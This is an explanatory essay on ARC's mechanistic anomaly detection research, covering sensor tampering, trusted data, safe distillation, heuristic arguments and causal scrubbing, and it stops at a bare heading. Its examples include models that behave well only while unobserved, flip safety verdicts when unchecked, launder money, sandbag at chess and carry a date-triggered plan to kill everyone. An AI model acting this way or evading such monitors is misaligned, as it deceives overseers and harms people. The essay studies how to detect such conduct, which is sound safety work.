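In the interview with Filan, Xu imagines checking on the diamond with a camera and a scale. The diamond is there half the time, so each sensor reads positive half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would read positive 25% of the time. They both do so 50% of the time because the same diamond triggers both, and an explanation has to account for that gap. With ten independent sensors, all would read positive only about 0.1% of the time, but with a real diamond triggering them, all ten would still do so half the time.

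Likewise, very few mechanisms could get every pixel, angle and moment right in footage from several cameras, so a good explanation has to include something that plays the role of a lasting object. A single light that is on half the time is much less informative, because almost anything, including a coin flip, could explain it.

Relying on a single sensor has another problem, which ARC doesn't think anyone can fix. Suppose the only signal comes from a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted data, a guard locks the door, the diamond stays, its weight presses on the plate, and the plate sends a signal. All four steps are part of the usual reason for the signal, and nothing identifies the diamond staying as the step the owner cares about. A detector that required the locked door would reject a diamond that was safe behind some other barrier. One that required only the pressed plate would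 accept a rock. If the owner adds a camera, its signal also depends on the diamond, but through light instead of weight. The diamond staying in place is the last step the two causal chains share, so the owner can pick it out by asking what makes the sensors agree.

The owner could also choose a much broader behaviour, such as the model's low average loss on its training data. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from this behaviour, which needs explaining too because a network with random weights would have a high loss. Its example is a financial assistant that usually gets a low loss by making good decisions, but on one input gets it by laundering money in a way the loss function doesn't penalise. With this choice, nobody has to list the behaviours that matter in advance, but the explanation has to account for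 everything the model is good at.

Researchers also have to choose how much of the system to explain. If the explanation covered how the AI came up with its plan, any new kind of plan could look anomalous, even one that kept the diamond safe. Xu suggested leaving the planner out and explaining only why a given action leads to a picture of a diamond. He had no firm answer to Filan's objection that people would then have to build the planner and the predictor as separate parts, or find the boundary between them inside one trained network, which may be about as hard as finding mechanisms.

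### Where trusted data could come from

Trusting an input means assuming that the behaviour came about without tampering, which is a weaker assumption than trusting the model. A model that behaves well in training only to avoid detection can still provide examples free of tampering.

The simplest approach is for people to write the action sequences themselves, keeping each one simple enough that they know what it does. An AI that has only learned to imitate human demonstrations could supply more. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that people still understand what such an AI is doing and can rule out tampering. They may lose that understanding once the AI has been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for high scores.

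People could also inspect complicated cases closely, as the inspectors at the AI-run firm do. This makes the data more varied, but each example takes a lot of work.

A third approach is to restrict the setting until tampering can't occur. Roger and colleagues did this in their datasets, three of which appear here:

| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted examples | Untrusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
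| Python code that may remove a diamond from a vault | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed contents | Code built from 29 easy templates | Code that also uses 76 hard templates, such as one that swaps in a fake vault |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Simple stories in plain English, from a small set of prompts | More elaborate stories, including some where the AI fools the auditor and some where it makes money by fraud |
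| Computer programs | Whether the program passes each of several tests | Functions of four lines or fewer | Longer functions |

Some simple examples weren't clean, so Roger and colleagues had to exclude functions of four lines or fewer that passed some tests despite being wrong. A real owner could do the same, since people can check functions that short, but they would have to check the code rather than just count lines. Among the stories, the trusted ones are also plainer in style, so a detector trained on them might flag elaborate writing instead of tampering.

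### New inputs like the trusted ones, and harder ones

How much the trusted data has to cover depends on the inputs the detector will be used on. Xu separates two cases, one where new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones and one where they don't.

If the source is the same and the owner has a million clean examples, the detector can flag every mechanism that never appeared among them. If the model tampers on one input in a billion, it has almost certainly never done so in the trusted data, so the detector will catch it when it does. A harmless mechanism causes a false alarm only if it never appeared in the million examples, so Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, which more data would lower.

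Xu's figure is too optimistic if a model has many rare mechanisms. Suppose it has a thousand harmless mechanisms, each active on one input in a million. About 370 of them would never appear in a million examples, and these would cause about 370 false alarms per million inputs. That rate is still manageable, and with ten million examples almost all of the mechanisms would appear at least once.

Even a steady source of data produces unfamiliar cases. Filan gave the example of an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia that its organisers call off a day later, when nothing like it appeared in the first million examples. Xu hopes the detector would pass the story if the AI still described what its cameras showed, and flag it if the AI started making things up. This requires a definition of "mechanism" under which making things up counts as a new mechanism but reporting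 unusual news does not, and Filan was sceptical that there is one.

When the new inputs are harder than the trusted ones, like the firm's most complicated jobs, the detector can't flag every unfamiliar input. It has to recognise the usual reason for the behaviour in settings that the trusted data doesn't cover. ARC considers this unavoidable for ELK.

The datasets from Roger and colleagues test this case. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted pieces of code and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted ones, every measurement indicates that the diamond is present when it is gone. The detector gets no labels for the untrusted code. On the stories, probes that Roger and colleagues trained on the trusted examples did clearly worse than guessing at telling real successes from faked ones. This is a reason for caution about relying on easy data, though probes are much cruder than the explanations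 ARC wants.

### Diverse data or clean data

More varied trusted data would help in both cases, since fewer harmless inputs would look new. But varied data is also harder to keep clean. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, as he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He thinks it is probably impossible to collect data diverse enough to limit false alarms without including some of the misbehaviour the detector is supposed to catch.

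Suppose the owner starts with 10,000 simple plans, all clean, and adds 90,000 complicated ones written by a capable AI. One percent of the complicated plans tamper with the camera, and inspectors find and remove nine out of ten of those. The remaining data is 99.9% clean, but it still includes 90 plans that tamper. If the detector flags only mechanisms that never appeared in the trusted data, it will accept that kind of tampering every time. Leaving out the complicated plans would avoid this, but then the detector would flag most of the AI's useful work.

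ARC's proposed test allows for a small amount of tampering in the trusted data, provided that people can put an upper limit on it. But to do that, they would have to estimate how much tampering their inspectors had missed. That estimate is least reliable for complicated plans, which supply most of the variety in that data.

The dilemma is less serious if a detector can work without much variety in its trusted data. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought only something much stranger would cause one. Matolcsi wasn't sure this counted as a disagreement, because there was no algorithm to disagree about.

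### Letting a slow model decide what counts as an anomaly

ARC often avoids these difficulties by working on an easier problem, safe distillation. Distillation means training a fast model to imitate a slower one. People trust the slow model, s, but it takes too long to run on every input. The fast model, f, gives nearly the same answers on the training data D, but people don't trust it to do so on other inputs. The task is to detect when f's answer differs from the one s would give, without running s.

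Christiano, Hilton and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the best estimate of a quantity Y that takes into account a set of arguments, Π. They first look for arguments that explain why the two models agree, which means arguments that make this estimate of their average squared difference low:

G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π), with x drawn from D

For a new input x*, they then estimate the slow model's answer from those arguments and a record of everything f computed:

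G(s(x*) | Π, the computation of f on x*)

Suppose the fast model f and the slow model s both judge whether a plan is safe. In f, unit J works out the correct verdict, and unit H turns on when nobody seems to be checking. The fast model outputs J's verdict if H is off and the opposite if H is on. In training, H is always off, so f outputs J's verdict, which matches the slow model's. Later, f judges a plan that would let a robber in. J's verdict is "unsafe", but H turns on and f outputs "safe". An estimate of s's output based on J would still be "unsafe", and the mismatch with f's output would expose f without running s.

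Once H was on, a real model might skip working out the right verdict, and then nothing in its computation could be used to predict the slow model's answer.

Anomalies are easier to define in safe distillation, where an anomaly is an input on which the two models would disagree. If the slow model would approve a strange new defence, it isn't an anomaly, and nobody has to decide whether it keeps the diamond safe "for the usual reason". Researchers can also test a detector by running the slow model on some of the inputs and comparing the results. But such spot checks aren't enough on their own. If the slow model s takes a thousand times as long as the fast model f, checking one input in a thousand doubles the total computation and still has a 99.9% chance of missing a single betrayal.

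The clean definition depends on a strong assumption. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) describes safe distillation as an option when people have a formal specification of what they want to elicit. In the hardest ELK cases, they don't have one. Matolcsi describes how a weaker model that people trust might still serve as a slow judge in practice, keeping up with a stronger model's quick answers by taking a long time to reason through each case. ARC thought somebody might really build such a judge, but mostly wanted to assume one existed for now, learn from the easier problem and drop the assumption later.

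### Chess, and whether the two models have anything in common

Matolcsi doubts that the slow model helps much and gives chess as an example. Suppose the fast model is a very strong chess program and the slow one is minimax, which searches every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the best move, assuming both sides play optimally from then on. Minimax plays perfectly but takes exponentially longer the further ahead it looks. The two often choose the same move. A detector can only notice the fast program playing badly on purpose if it has an explanation of why the two usually agree, and Matolcsi can't imagine how to match the program's activations to parts of the minimax search.

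A chess program may treat a queen as worth about nine pawns, while minimax assigns values only to wins, draws and losses at the end of the game. Both will usually avoid giving up a queen for nothing, but no step in one corresponds to a step in the other. Linking them would mean explaining why queens tend to win games, which is a fact about chess itself.

ARC once thought it might treat such facts as brute regularities that need no explanation. It rejected this idea in a 2026 reply in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. If an explanation can assume a queen's value, it's hard to see why it couldn't also assume that "the model tells the truth". ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For instance, it should be possible to work out how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances from the program's structure, more accurately than by playing out games. This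 removes an awkward exception, but ARC can no longer avoid the difficulty in Matolcsi's example.

Chess is an extreme case because minimax works so differently from a neural network. Two language models that learned from similar text might have much more in common, but Matolcsi is nearly as pessimistic about them. The fast model might answer in a single pass through its network while the slow one writes out a long chain of reasoning, and it isn't clear how to match the two. If the models can also search the web or consult people, the explanation has to include facts about the web and about people. These are good reasons to expect the matching to be hard, but only the chess example comes close to showing that it is hopeless. ARC can't dismiss that example as unrealistic, because it wants methods that work even under worst-case assumptions.

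The best argument for studying safe distillation anyway is that it is a special case of the full problem. A method that can't detect when a fast model departs from a well-defined standard is unlikely to detect departures from a standard nobody can define. According to Matolcsi, ARC thought it would have to solve safe distillation on the way to mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC also hoped to use a slow judge to find which parts of a model needed explaining. Researchers would treat the fast model and the judge as one system, ask why the judge so rarely flags a problem, and trace the answer back to parts of the fast model. Matolcsi says there was no actual plan for doing this. The 2026 reply suggests that the lack of a plan may no longer matter, because ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model's learned structure instead of separate explanations for chosen behaviours.

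The idea of a slow standard has lasted longer than that hope. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview still lists a well-defined function for scoring a model's outputs as one of its plan's requirements, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. ARC has spent very little time on it recently. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that defining goals by the causes of regularities, such as the diamond's appearance on camera, has also received little attention, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

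## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour

Researchers need to know what counts as an explanation before they can search for one, but there is no accepted definition. Those who study the insides of neural networks have mostly worked without one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of their field, finds that most studies use ad hoc evaluations with no shared theory, and that researchers often don't define the basic units that make up mechanisms. ARC has tried to be more precise with what it calls heuristic arguments. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, has proposed a test called causal scrubbing.

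Mechanistic anomaly detection needs explanations that include steps that can fail on a new input. In the interview with Filan, Xu considers an AI that checks the date every day and will kill everyone once it reaches day 50. Training stops at day 40, so the AI behaves perfectly throughout. "It behaved well on every day of training" is true, but it gives people nothing to check later. A better explanation is that the AI behaves well because it checks whether it is before day 50, and during training the answer is always yes. On day 50 the answer is no, and people can notice this without knowing what the AI is about to do.

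### Why a proof is too much to ask

Proofs are usually out of reach for anything as complicated as a physical simulation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with a frictionless billiard table. Fifteen balls start at random places in the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to find the chance that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds.

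An exact calculation would have to track 60 numbers at once, because each of the 15 balls has a position and a velocity in two dimensions. If you treat the balls as independent, you only need to track the four numbers that describe a typical ball. Each ball soon becomes equally likely to be in either half, so the answer is about 50%.

Proving this would require ruling out every way the balls could do something else. For example, if they all start out moving almost straight up and down in separate columns, they never collide and never leave the left half. Larger systems allow much stranger exceptions. The same simplification would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which life evolves, so proving that it works would require showing that life is rare in such systems. The vault's predictor poses the same difficulty if it simulates atoms.

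A proof can also leave you none the wiser. Suppose a function takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and always outputs 1. You could prove this by trying all 1,048,576 combinations, but then you would have a million checks that all came out right for no apparent reason. Christiano and colleagues count this as an explanation, but a bad one. They suggest that the quality of an explanation π of a fact φ depends on how likely it makes the fact and how much it asks you to accept, roughly as follows:

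log G(φ | π) − |π|

As before, G is a best estimate, here of the fact's probability, and |π| is the explanation's length. They don't think this exact formula is right, because some steps are more surprising than others, but it shows why a million-line proof of a million coincidences scores badly.

### Why a measurement is too little

The easiest way to learn about the function is to run it on 1,000 random inputs. If it outputs 1 every time, this is stronger evidence than any heuristic argument, because you can't have overlooked a key consideration. But you still don't know why the function outputs 1. You would get the same result if somebody had scrambled its code so thoroughly that nobody could understand it.

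Measured correlations inside a model have the same limitation. Suppose researchers find that the vault's camera and scale agree on every trusted input, which is the fact they wanted to explain. When both sensors next report a diamond, the correlation gives the researchers no step to check, and a thief who fools both sensors will produce the same agreement.

Christiano and colleagues call reasoning from samples "inductive" and reasoning from a function's own structure "deductive". They want explanations to be deductive, but they can't formally define the difference. Banning randomness isn't enough, because you could test the function on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and learn just as little about why it outputs 1. This is a serious gap, since the whole approach depends on distinguishing knowing why something happens from only knowing that it does.

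### Starting from independence

A heuristic argument is an estimate that treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a reason not to. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, both would be true about once in 85 tries. But one of the two numbers must be even, so the estimate drops to zero. For x and x + 2, the known corrections are much smaller. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

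Such arguments are common in mathematics, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that little earlier work tried to formalize their rules. ARC wants rules that a computer could apply to a neural network, where the quantities are the activations of its units.

The simplest rule is to estimate the average of each unit, working from the inputs to the output and treating everything as independent. This goes wrong when two units depend on the same input. In one small logic circuit from Christiano and colleagues, the rule gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 25%.

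Covariance propagation corrects this by also keeping track of the covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two tend to be high at the same time and zero if they are independent. A quantity's covariance with itself is called its variance. For a product, the rule is:

E[xy] = E[x] · E[y] + Cov(x, y)

Here is an example with two steps. The inputs z₁ and z₂ are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first step computes two sums:

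x = z₁ + z₂ and y = 1 + z₂

The second step multiplies x and y. The average of x is 0 and the average of y is 1, so if they were independent, their product would average 0 × 1 = 0. But both sums contain z₂, which has variance 1, and they share nothing else, so Cov(x, y) = 1. Adding this covariance gives the corrected estimate, 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

You can check this by multiplying out the product, which gives z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1, so the corrected estimate is exact.

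The only item in the explanation here is that x and y vary together because both contain z₂. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units, and most of their covariances may hardly matter. In this framework, an explanation is a list of the pairs that matter, and the estimate treats the units in every other pair as unrelated.

Longer computations also involve interactions between three or more quantities that can't be reduced to pairs. Covariance propagation assumes that there are none. The more general method, cumulant propagation, can keep track of them too, at a higher computational cost. (A cumulant measures the part of an interaction among several quantities that smaller groups of them don't account for. Averages and covariances are the two simplest kinds.)

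### Where the estimates go wrong

Leaving things out can produce impossible answers. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The explanation lists a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and another of 0.9 between Y and Z, but doesn't mention X and Z, so the method sets their covariance to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as:

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

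A square can't have a negative average. The mistake is to assume that X and Z are unrelated, when both are closely tied to Y. If you fill in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead, the estimate becomes 0.42, which is at least possible. Christiano and colleagues could fix the problem for pairs with moderate extra computation, but for interactions among more quantities they knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

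In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good method for estimating quantities from heuristic arguments should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, an irrelevant argument shouldn't change the estimate, and if a quantity is proven to be non-negative, its estimate shouldn't be negative. Cumulant propagation doesn't meet this last requirement, and they knew of no method that had all six properties. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described such a method as hypothetical, and added the informal principle that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

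Even an ideal method could be misled by true statements. Suppose you want to estimate the sum of three numbers, each of which is either +1 or −1. At first, your estimate is 0. Then somebody proves that the first number is +1, so your estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and your new estimate is further from it than your old one. Someone who chooses which facts to show you can mislead you this way deliberately, so it matters who supplies the explanation, especially if it's the AI that people are trying to check. Christiano and colleagues thought that the worst versions of this problem affect only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that if ordinary quantities turned out to be affected too, it would call the whole project into question.

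### A worked example: gliders

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries the approach on the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across empty space, reappearing one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

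Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and know nothing about its rules. They have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its own cell is live, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of timesteps, 100 times as often, so they suspect that some object is travelling from the first sensor to the second.

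Researchers train a model to produce realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the surplus of joint patterns. They don't know that it does this by randomly filling a large grid, with 10% of the cells live, and simulating it for 1,000 steps. The task is to explain why this computation produces so many joint patterns.

The crudest argument treats every cell as independent at every step. It estimates that 10% of cells are alive at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The first-step estimate is correct because the starting cells are independent. The second is too low because neighbouring cells now depend on some of the same earlier cells. The argument also doesn't account for clusters of cells that settle into a stable shape and stay alive indefinitely. More importantly, treating all cells as independent makes the two sensors independent too, so the argument explains none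 of the surplus.

A better argument adds a specific chain of events. Sometimes the starting grid contains a glider heading along the diagonal, and nothing gets in its way. The rules then imply that the glider will pass the first sensor and, 100 steps later, the second.

ARC puts the chance of a glider at about 0.004% per cell. A glider goes through four shapes, or phases, as it moves, and each has five live cells, so this figure matches 4 × 0.1⁵. But a glider also needs dead cells. Each phase fits in a square of nine cells, so the other four have to be dead:

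0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00066% for one phase, or about 0.0026% for all four

ARC then uses its chance per cell as a rate per timestep. This leaves out two corrections that happen to nearly cancel. Any of the glider's five live cells can set off a sensor, which multiplies the rate by five. But live cells right next to a new glider can destroy it, and if the 16 cells around its square also have to be dead, only about 18.5% of gliders qualify. Together, these corrections change the rate from 0.0026% to about 0.0024%.

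| Source of the figure | Joint patterns, as a share of timesteps |
|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 0.0001% |
| Glider argument, counting the dead cells | 0.0026% |
| Glider argument, ARC's rough figure | 0.004% |
| What the scientists observe | 0.01% |

Accounting for gliders raises the estimate 26-fold if the dead cells are counted, or 40-fold by ARC's figure, but the observed rate is a hundred times the original estimate, so more than half of the joint patterns remain unexplained. The argument ignores gliders that form after the start, which makes the estimate too low, and underestimates how much debris a glider may run into, which makes it too high. ARC also made up the observed rates for illustration, so the example shows what it means for an argument to account for a correlation, but it isn't evidence that anyone can find such arguments for a real network.

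The scientists can now use the argument as a test. When the model next produces a joint pattern, they check the grid it simulated to see whether the five cells of a glider appeared at the start and whether the glider's path was clear. If both are true, the explanation covers this pattern. It doesn't cover a case where one glider hit the first sensor and a different one happened to hit the second 100 steps later, even though the readings are identical.

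A computer could carry out this check without any concept of a glider, because the argument specifies which cells to look at. But the check is strict enough to reject a real glider from an unusual source, such as a "glider gun" that produces them one after another. It is easy only because the argument comes down to two yes-or-no conditions. ARC says it isn't obvious how to do the same for heuristic arguments in general, though it thinks it can be done for cumulant propagation.

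### The alternative: causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts with the working model and destroys every relationship that shouldn't matter if a proposed explanation is right, rather than building up an estimate from a list of correlations. The explanation passes if the model still performs as well as before. ARC considers this another plausible way to define an explanation and expects it to run into similar difficulties.

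An explanation in this sense has to specify which parts of the model matter and what each of them computes. Redwood's example is a small model that receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the proposed explanation, one unit checks the first number, another checks the second, and a third does nothing useful. Suppose the model is running on the input (5, 6, 7). The explanation implies that researchers can make these replacements without affecting the answer:

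| Unit | What it supposedly does | Where its activation can come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Checks if the first number is above 3 | Any input whose first number is above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| Second | Checks if the second number is above 3 | Any input whose second number is above 3 | (1, 9, 2) |
| Third | Nothing that matters | Any input | (2, 2, 2) |

Causal scrubbing randomly makes all the replacements the explanation allows, over many inputs. If the first unit really computes the sum of all three numbers, its activation on (8, 0, 4) will be wrong for (5, 6, 7), and the model will perform worse.

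Researchers often test whether part of a model matters by setting its activation to zero, but this can mislead them. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that normally relies on its first two parts. During training, the second part was sometimes switched off, so the model learned to use a third part as a backup. If researchers set the second part's activation to zero, the backup takes over and the second part seems useless. If they replace its activation with one from a different input, the model relies on the wrong information and its performance drops, which shows that the part matters.

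Redwood reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered. Suppose the real model has a loss of 0.5, which rises to 2.0 when researchers shuffle the correct answers so that they no longer match its outputs. If the scrubbed model has a loss of 0.8, the explanation has recovered 1.2 of the 1.5 points between 0.5 and 2.0, or 80%.

The method could also be used to detect anomalies. In the toy network from the earlier sections, the explanation on trusted data would be that only the "safe" unit matters. The scrubbed network therefore takes the "screen" unit's activation from a random trusted input, and that unit is off on every trusted input. When a robber puts up a screen, the real network predicts a picture of a diamond and the scrubbed one doesn't, so the owner can flag the plan.

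### How wrong explanations pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial computations whose workings were already known. The method correctly identified true explanations and could measure how wrong a false one was, which is useful evidence that it works as intended. However, it failed to reject some false explanations.

Causal scrubbing only tests whether a unit sorts inputs into the same groups as the explanation does. On trusted data, it therefore can't distinguish "the diamond is safe" from "the picture shows a diamond", which was also the problem with the probes.

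An explanation can pass Redwood's causal scrubbing test without being informative. The method lets researchers rewrite the model in any form that gives the same outputs, including a lookup table that lists the answer to every input. An explanation based on such a table would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats this as acceptable because the method is only meant to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs more than faithfulness, because a lookup table built from trusted data has no entry for a new input.

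Measuring average performance can also miss errors in an explanation, because replacing activations may make the model worse on some inputs and better on others. Scheurer and colleagues found that false explanations can go undetected when these effects cancel out. They also warn that a model with a high loss is easy to match. If a model is right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, an explanation that reduces it to random guessing will do just as well.

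The most troubling fault is that an explanation can include information the model never had. Suppose a model plays a quiz of yes-or-no questions that it has no idea how to answer. Half of the rounds are practice and don't count, so it guesses. In the other half, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it always passes and its total score is zero.

Suppose someone proposes that the model knows the answers and gives them whenever a round counts. If the right answer in a counting round is "yes", this explanation implies that the model's output should be the same as in any other round where it supposedly says "yes", so causal scrubbing can take the output from any of those rounds. Half of them are practice rounds in which the model happened to guess "yes", and the other half are counting rounds in which it actually passed. The scrubbed model therefore says "yes" half the time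 and passes the other half. When the right answer is "no", it likewise says "no" half the time and passes the other half, so it averages 5 points per counting round and never gives a wrong answer.

The right answers came from the explanation, which the test used to decide which rounds were equivalent. The fraud is easy to spot in this example because the scrubbed model scores better than the real one. But somebody could hide it by leaving out of the explanation something the model does well, so that the loss offsets the gain and the two scores match.

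## Finding the explanation

Even with a definition of "explanation", researchers would still have to find an explanation for a particular model with billions of weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 plan had three steps: define explanations, find them for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a new case of a behaviour has the same explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano wrote that the second step was the most likely to be the main technical risk. He had some intuition for why the other two steps should be possible and expected significant progress on them within six months, but he had no simple story for why finding explanations should be possible.

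The six-month forecast was too optimistic, since ARC still has no accepted definition four years later. Christiano expected ARC to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its effort on finding explanations, because it's much easier to ask whether you can find something once you know what it is.

A sceptic might suspect that ARC has hidden the whole difficulty of aligning AI in this step. Christiano replied that people usually get stuck earlier, because they can't define what they want. With a definition and a program that scores candidate explanations, researchers would have a well-posed search problem, which would be progress even if the search proved infeasible. This defence is fair, but it depends on a definition that ARC doesn't have.

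### An explanation nobody has to read

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, usually want explanations that people can understand, but ARC can use explanations that people can't. Christiano illustrates the kind ARC needs with a deliberately oversimplified example, a model with a single "human neuron" that represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers check that faces appear in the predicted video when the neuron is on, and that it tends to be on when they would expect a person to be there. If the neuron captures what the model believes about people, it will be off when somebody has tampered with the camera to show a face.

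Finding this neuron is the hard part of explaining why faces appear, and an interpretability researcher would have to find it too. Christiano expects real models to represent people in a messier way, perhaps as a complicated function of many activations, but thinks both tasks would still require finding that function. The interpretability researcher would also have to make it understandable, which ARC does not need to do.

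The two checks don't prove that researchers have found the right neuron. A neuron that, like unit C in the toy network, is on whenever the picture will show a face would pass both checks on trusted data. Christiano acknowledges that ARC's standard may be higher in one respect, because an account that satisfies an interpretability researcher might not count as a valid heuristic argument.

An unreadable explanation can still be useful if an algorithm can use it to answer questions. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. People would never learn directly from the explanation that the program isn't trying. But if they asked for the program's chance of winning the current game, they would get a lower number, because the explanation would have to include how trying leads to winning.

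### Searching for both at once

The argument that this search is computationally feasible starts from the hope that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, and the same number may be enough to specify why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output.

Suppose people found models by trying settings at random. If only one setting of 20 bits works, finding it takes about a million tries. If a 15-bit explanation accounts for what the model does, finding the explanation the same way takes about 33,000 tries. The explanation takes less compute to find because it's shorter, provided that scoring a candidate explanation takes no more compute than scoring a candidate model.

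Large models are trained through many small changes, so the argument has to work one step at a time. In a local search, each step tries small random changes to the model and keeps one that reduces the loss. Suppose a successful change takes 10 bits to specify, so that finding it takes about 1,000 tries. If researchers already have a good explanation of the old model, and updating it also takes at most 10 bits, they can find the update in about 1,000 tries. Repeating this throughout training keeps the computation needed to explain the model in line with the computation needed to train it. In practice, large models are trained with gradient descent, which calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest. That is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument that worked for local search could very plausibly be extended to it.

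Starting early matters because a finished model may be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that it's possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would, in the worst case, reveal nothing useful. According to its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center's way around this is to watch the training process, so that researchers could record each new structure as it forms.

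This makes the method awkward to adopt. Suppose a company were only adding further training to a model it had built years earlier. Matolcsi understood ARC's position to be that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The explanation would also have to begin while a language model was still learning to predict text, before it was given the job of guarding a vault, and be general enough to adapt to that job later.

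### How the Game of Life breaks the argument

An explanation can be larger than the model it explains. Christiano estimates that about 200 bits are enough to express the rules of the Game of Life, but a correlation in what the sensors record might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Finding a particular 250-bit string by random search takes about a quadrillion times as many tries as finding a 200-bit one. Larger patterns would take even more tries, and the rules put no limit on their size.

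Christiano repaired the argument by also counting the computation used to run the model. Gliders create a large correlation between the two sensors only because the model simulates a grid big enough for gliders to turn up by chance. By the count in the previous section, about one starting cell in 38,000 begins a suitable glider, so someone who simulates a few hundred thousand random cells should find several. A pattern too rare to appear in such a search would also be too rare to explain much of the correlation. The search can therefore take less computation than running the model once, even though the pattern is longer than the rules.

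The conjecture was then revised to say that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. Christiano called this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample. This is modest support, because the revision addresses one counterexample to the earlier version, and random grids are unusually easy to search. The conjecture also depends on some efficient procedure being able to tell the two mechanisms apart.

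### Facts about the world

Matolcsi's biggest fear about the search is that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, which nobody can recover from the model's weights. An explanation has to accept this as an empirical regularity, something the model picked up from its data. But if an explanation can accept any regularity, it can also accept "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", which could conceal deception.

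The search can also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. If the search gets a better score for deeper explanations, it may use its budget to derive Newton's theory, which the model never used. Matolcsi saw no way to make the search explain everything relevant to deception before the budget ran out.

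One reader replied that training already settles choices like these. A model memorises Obama's name but compresses its knowledge of falling fruit into something more general, without being told to do either. An explanation trained in parallel, with a suitable loss, might take the same facts as basic. It wouldn't take "the model acts deceptively" as basic, because a deceptive model works out how to behave from its goals. Matolcsi was not convinced, because a model in training only has to learn what improves its performance, while the explanation has to include a hidden motive that doesn't improve performance, without wasting effort on countless other things that don't improve it either.

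An ARC researcher initially hoped to leave the problem until later, but came to agree that no realistic application could avoid it. ARC had considered using a second network to generate the inputs and a third to judge whether the outputs were catastrophic, so that it would only have to explain computations. But the generator would also have to learn from real data, which would raise the same problem.

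In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC rules out brute facts about the computation itself. It still allows brute facts about the data but prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. The single explanation of a trillion-parameter model would be roughly as large as the model, and the algorithm using it would work out incidental details only when a question required them.

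This is a good answer to the worry that deception could pass as a brute fact. It only partly answers how to divide the search's effort, because researchers still have to decide which facts about the data to include. ARC proposes including whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, but hasn't tested this.

ARC's 2026 overview defends a looser standard for explaining the data than for explaining the model. How often people ask a chatbot for homework help, for example, can't be deduced and has to be counted. Counting is acceptable for the data because nothing has shaped nature to look good to people or fool them, whereas training has shaped the model's weights to look good and possibly to fool. This argument is less reassuring if other AI systems produce much of the data.

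### Competing with sampling

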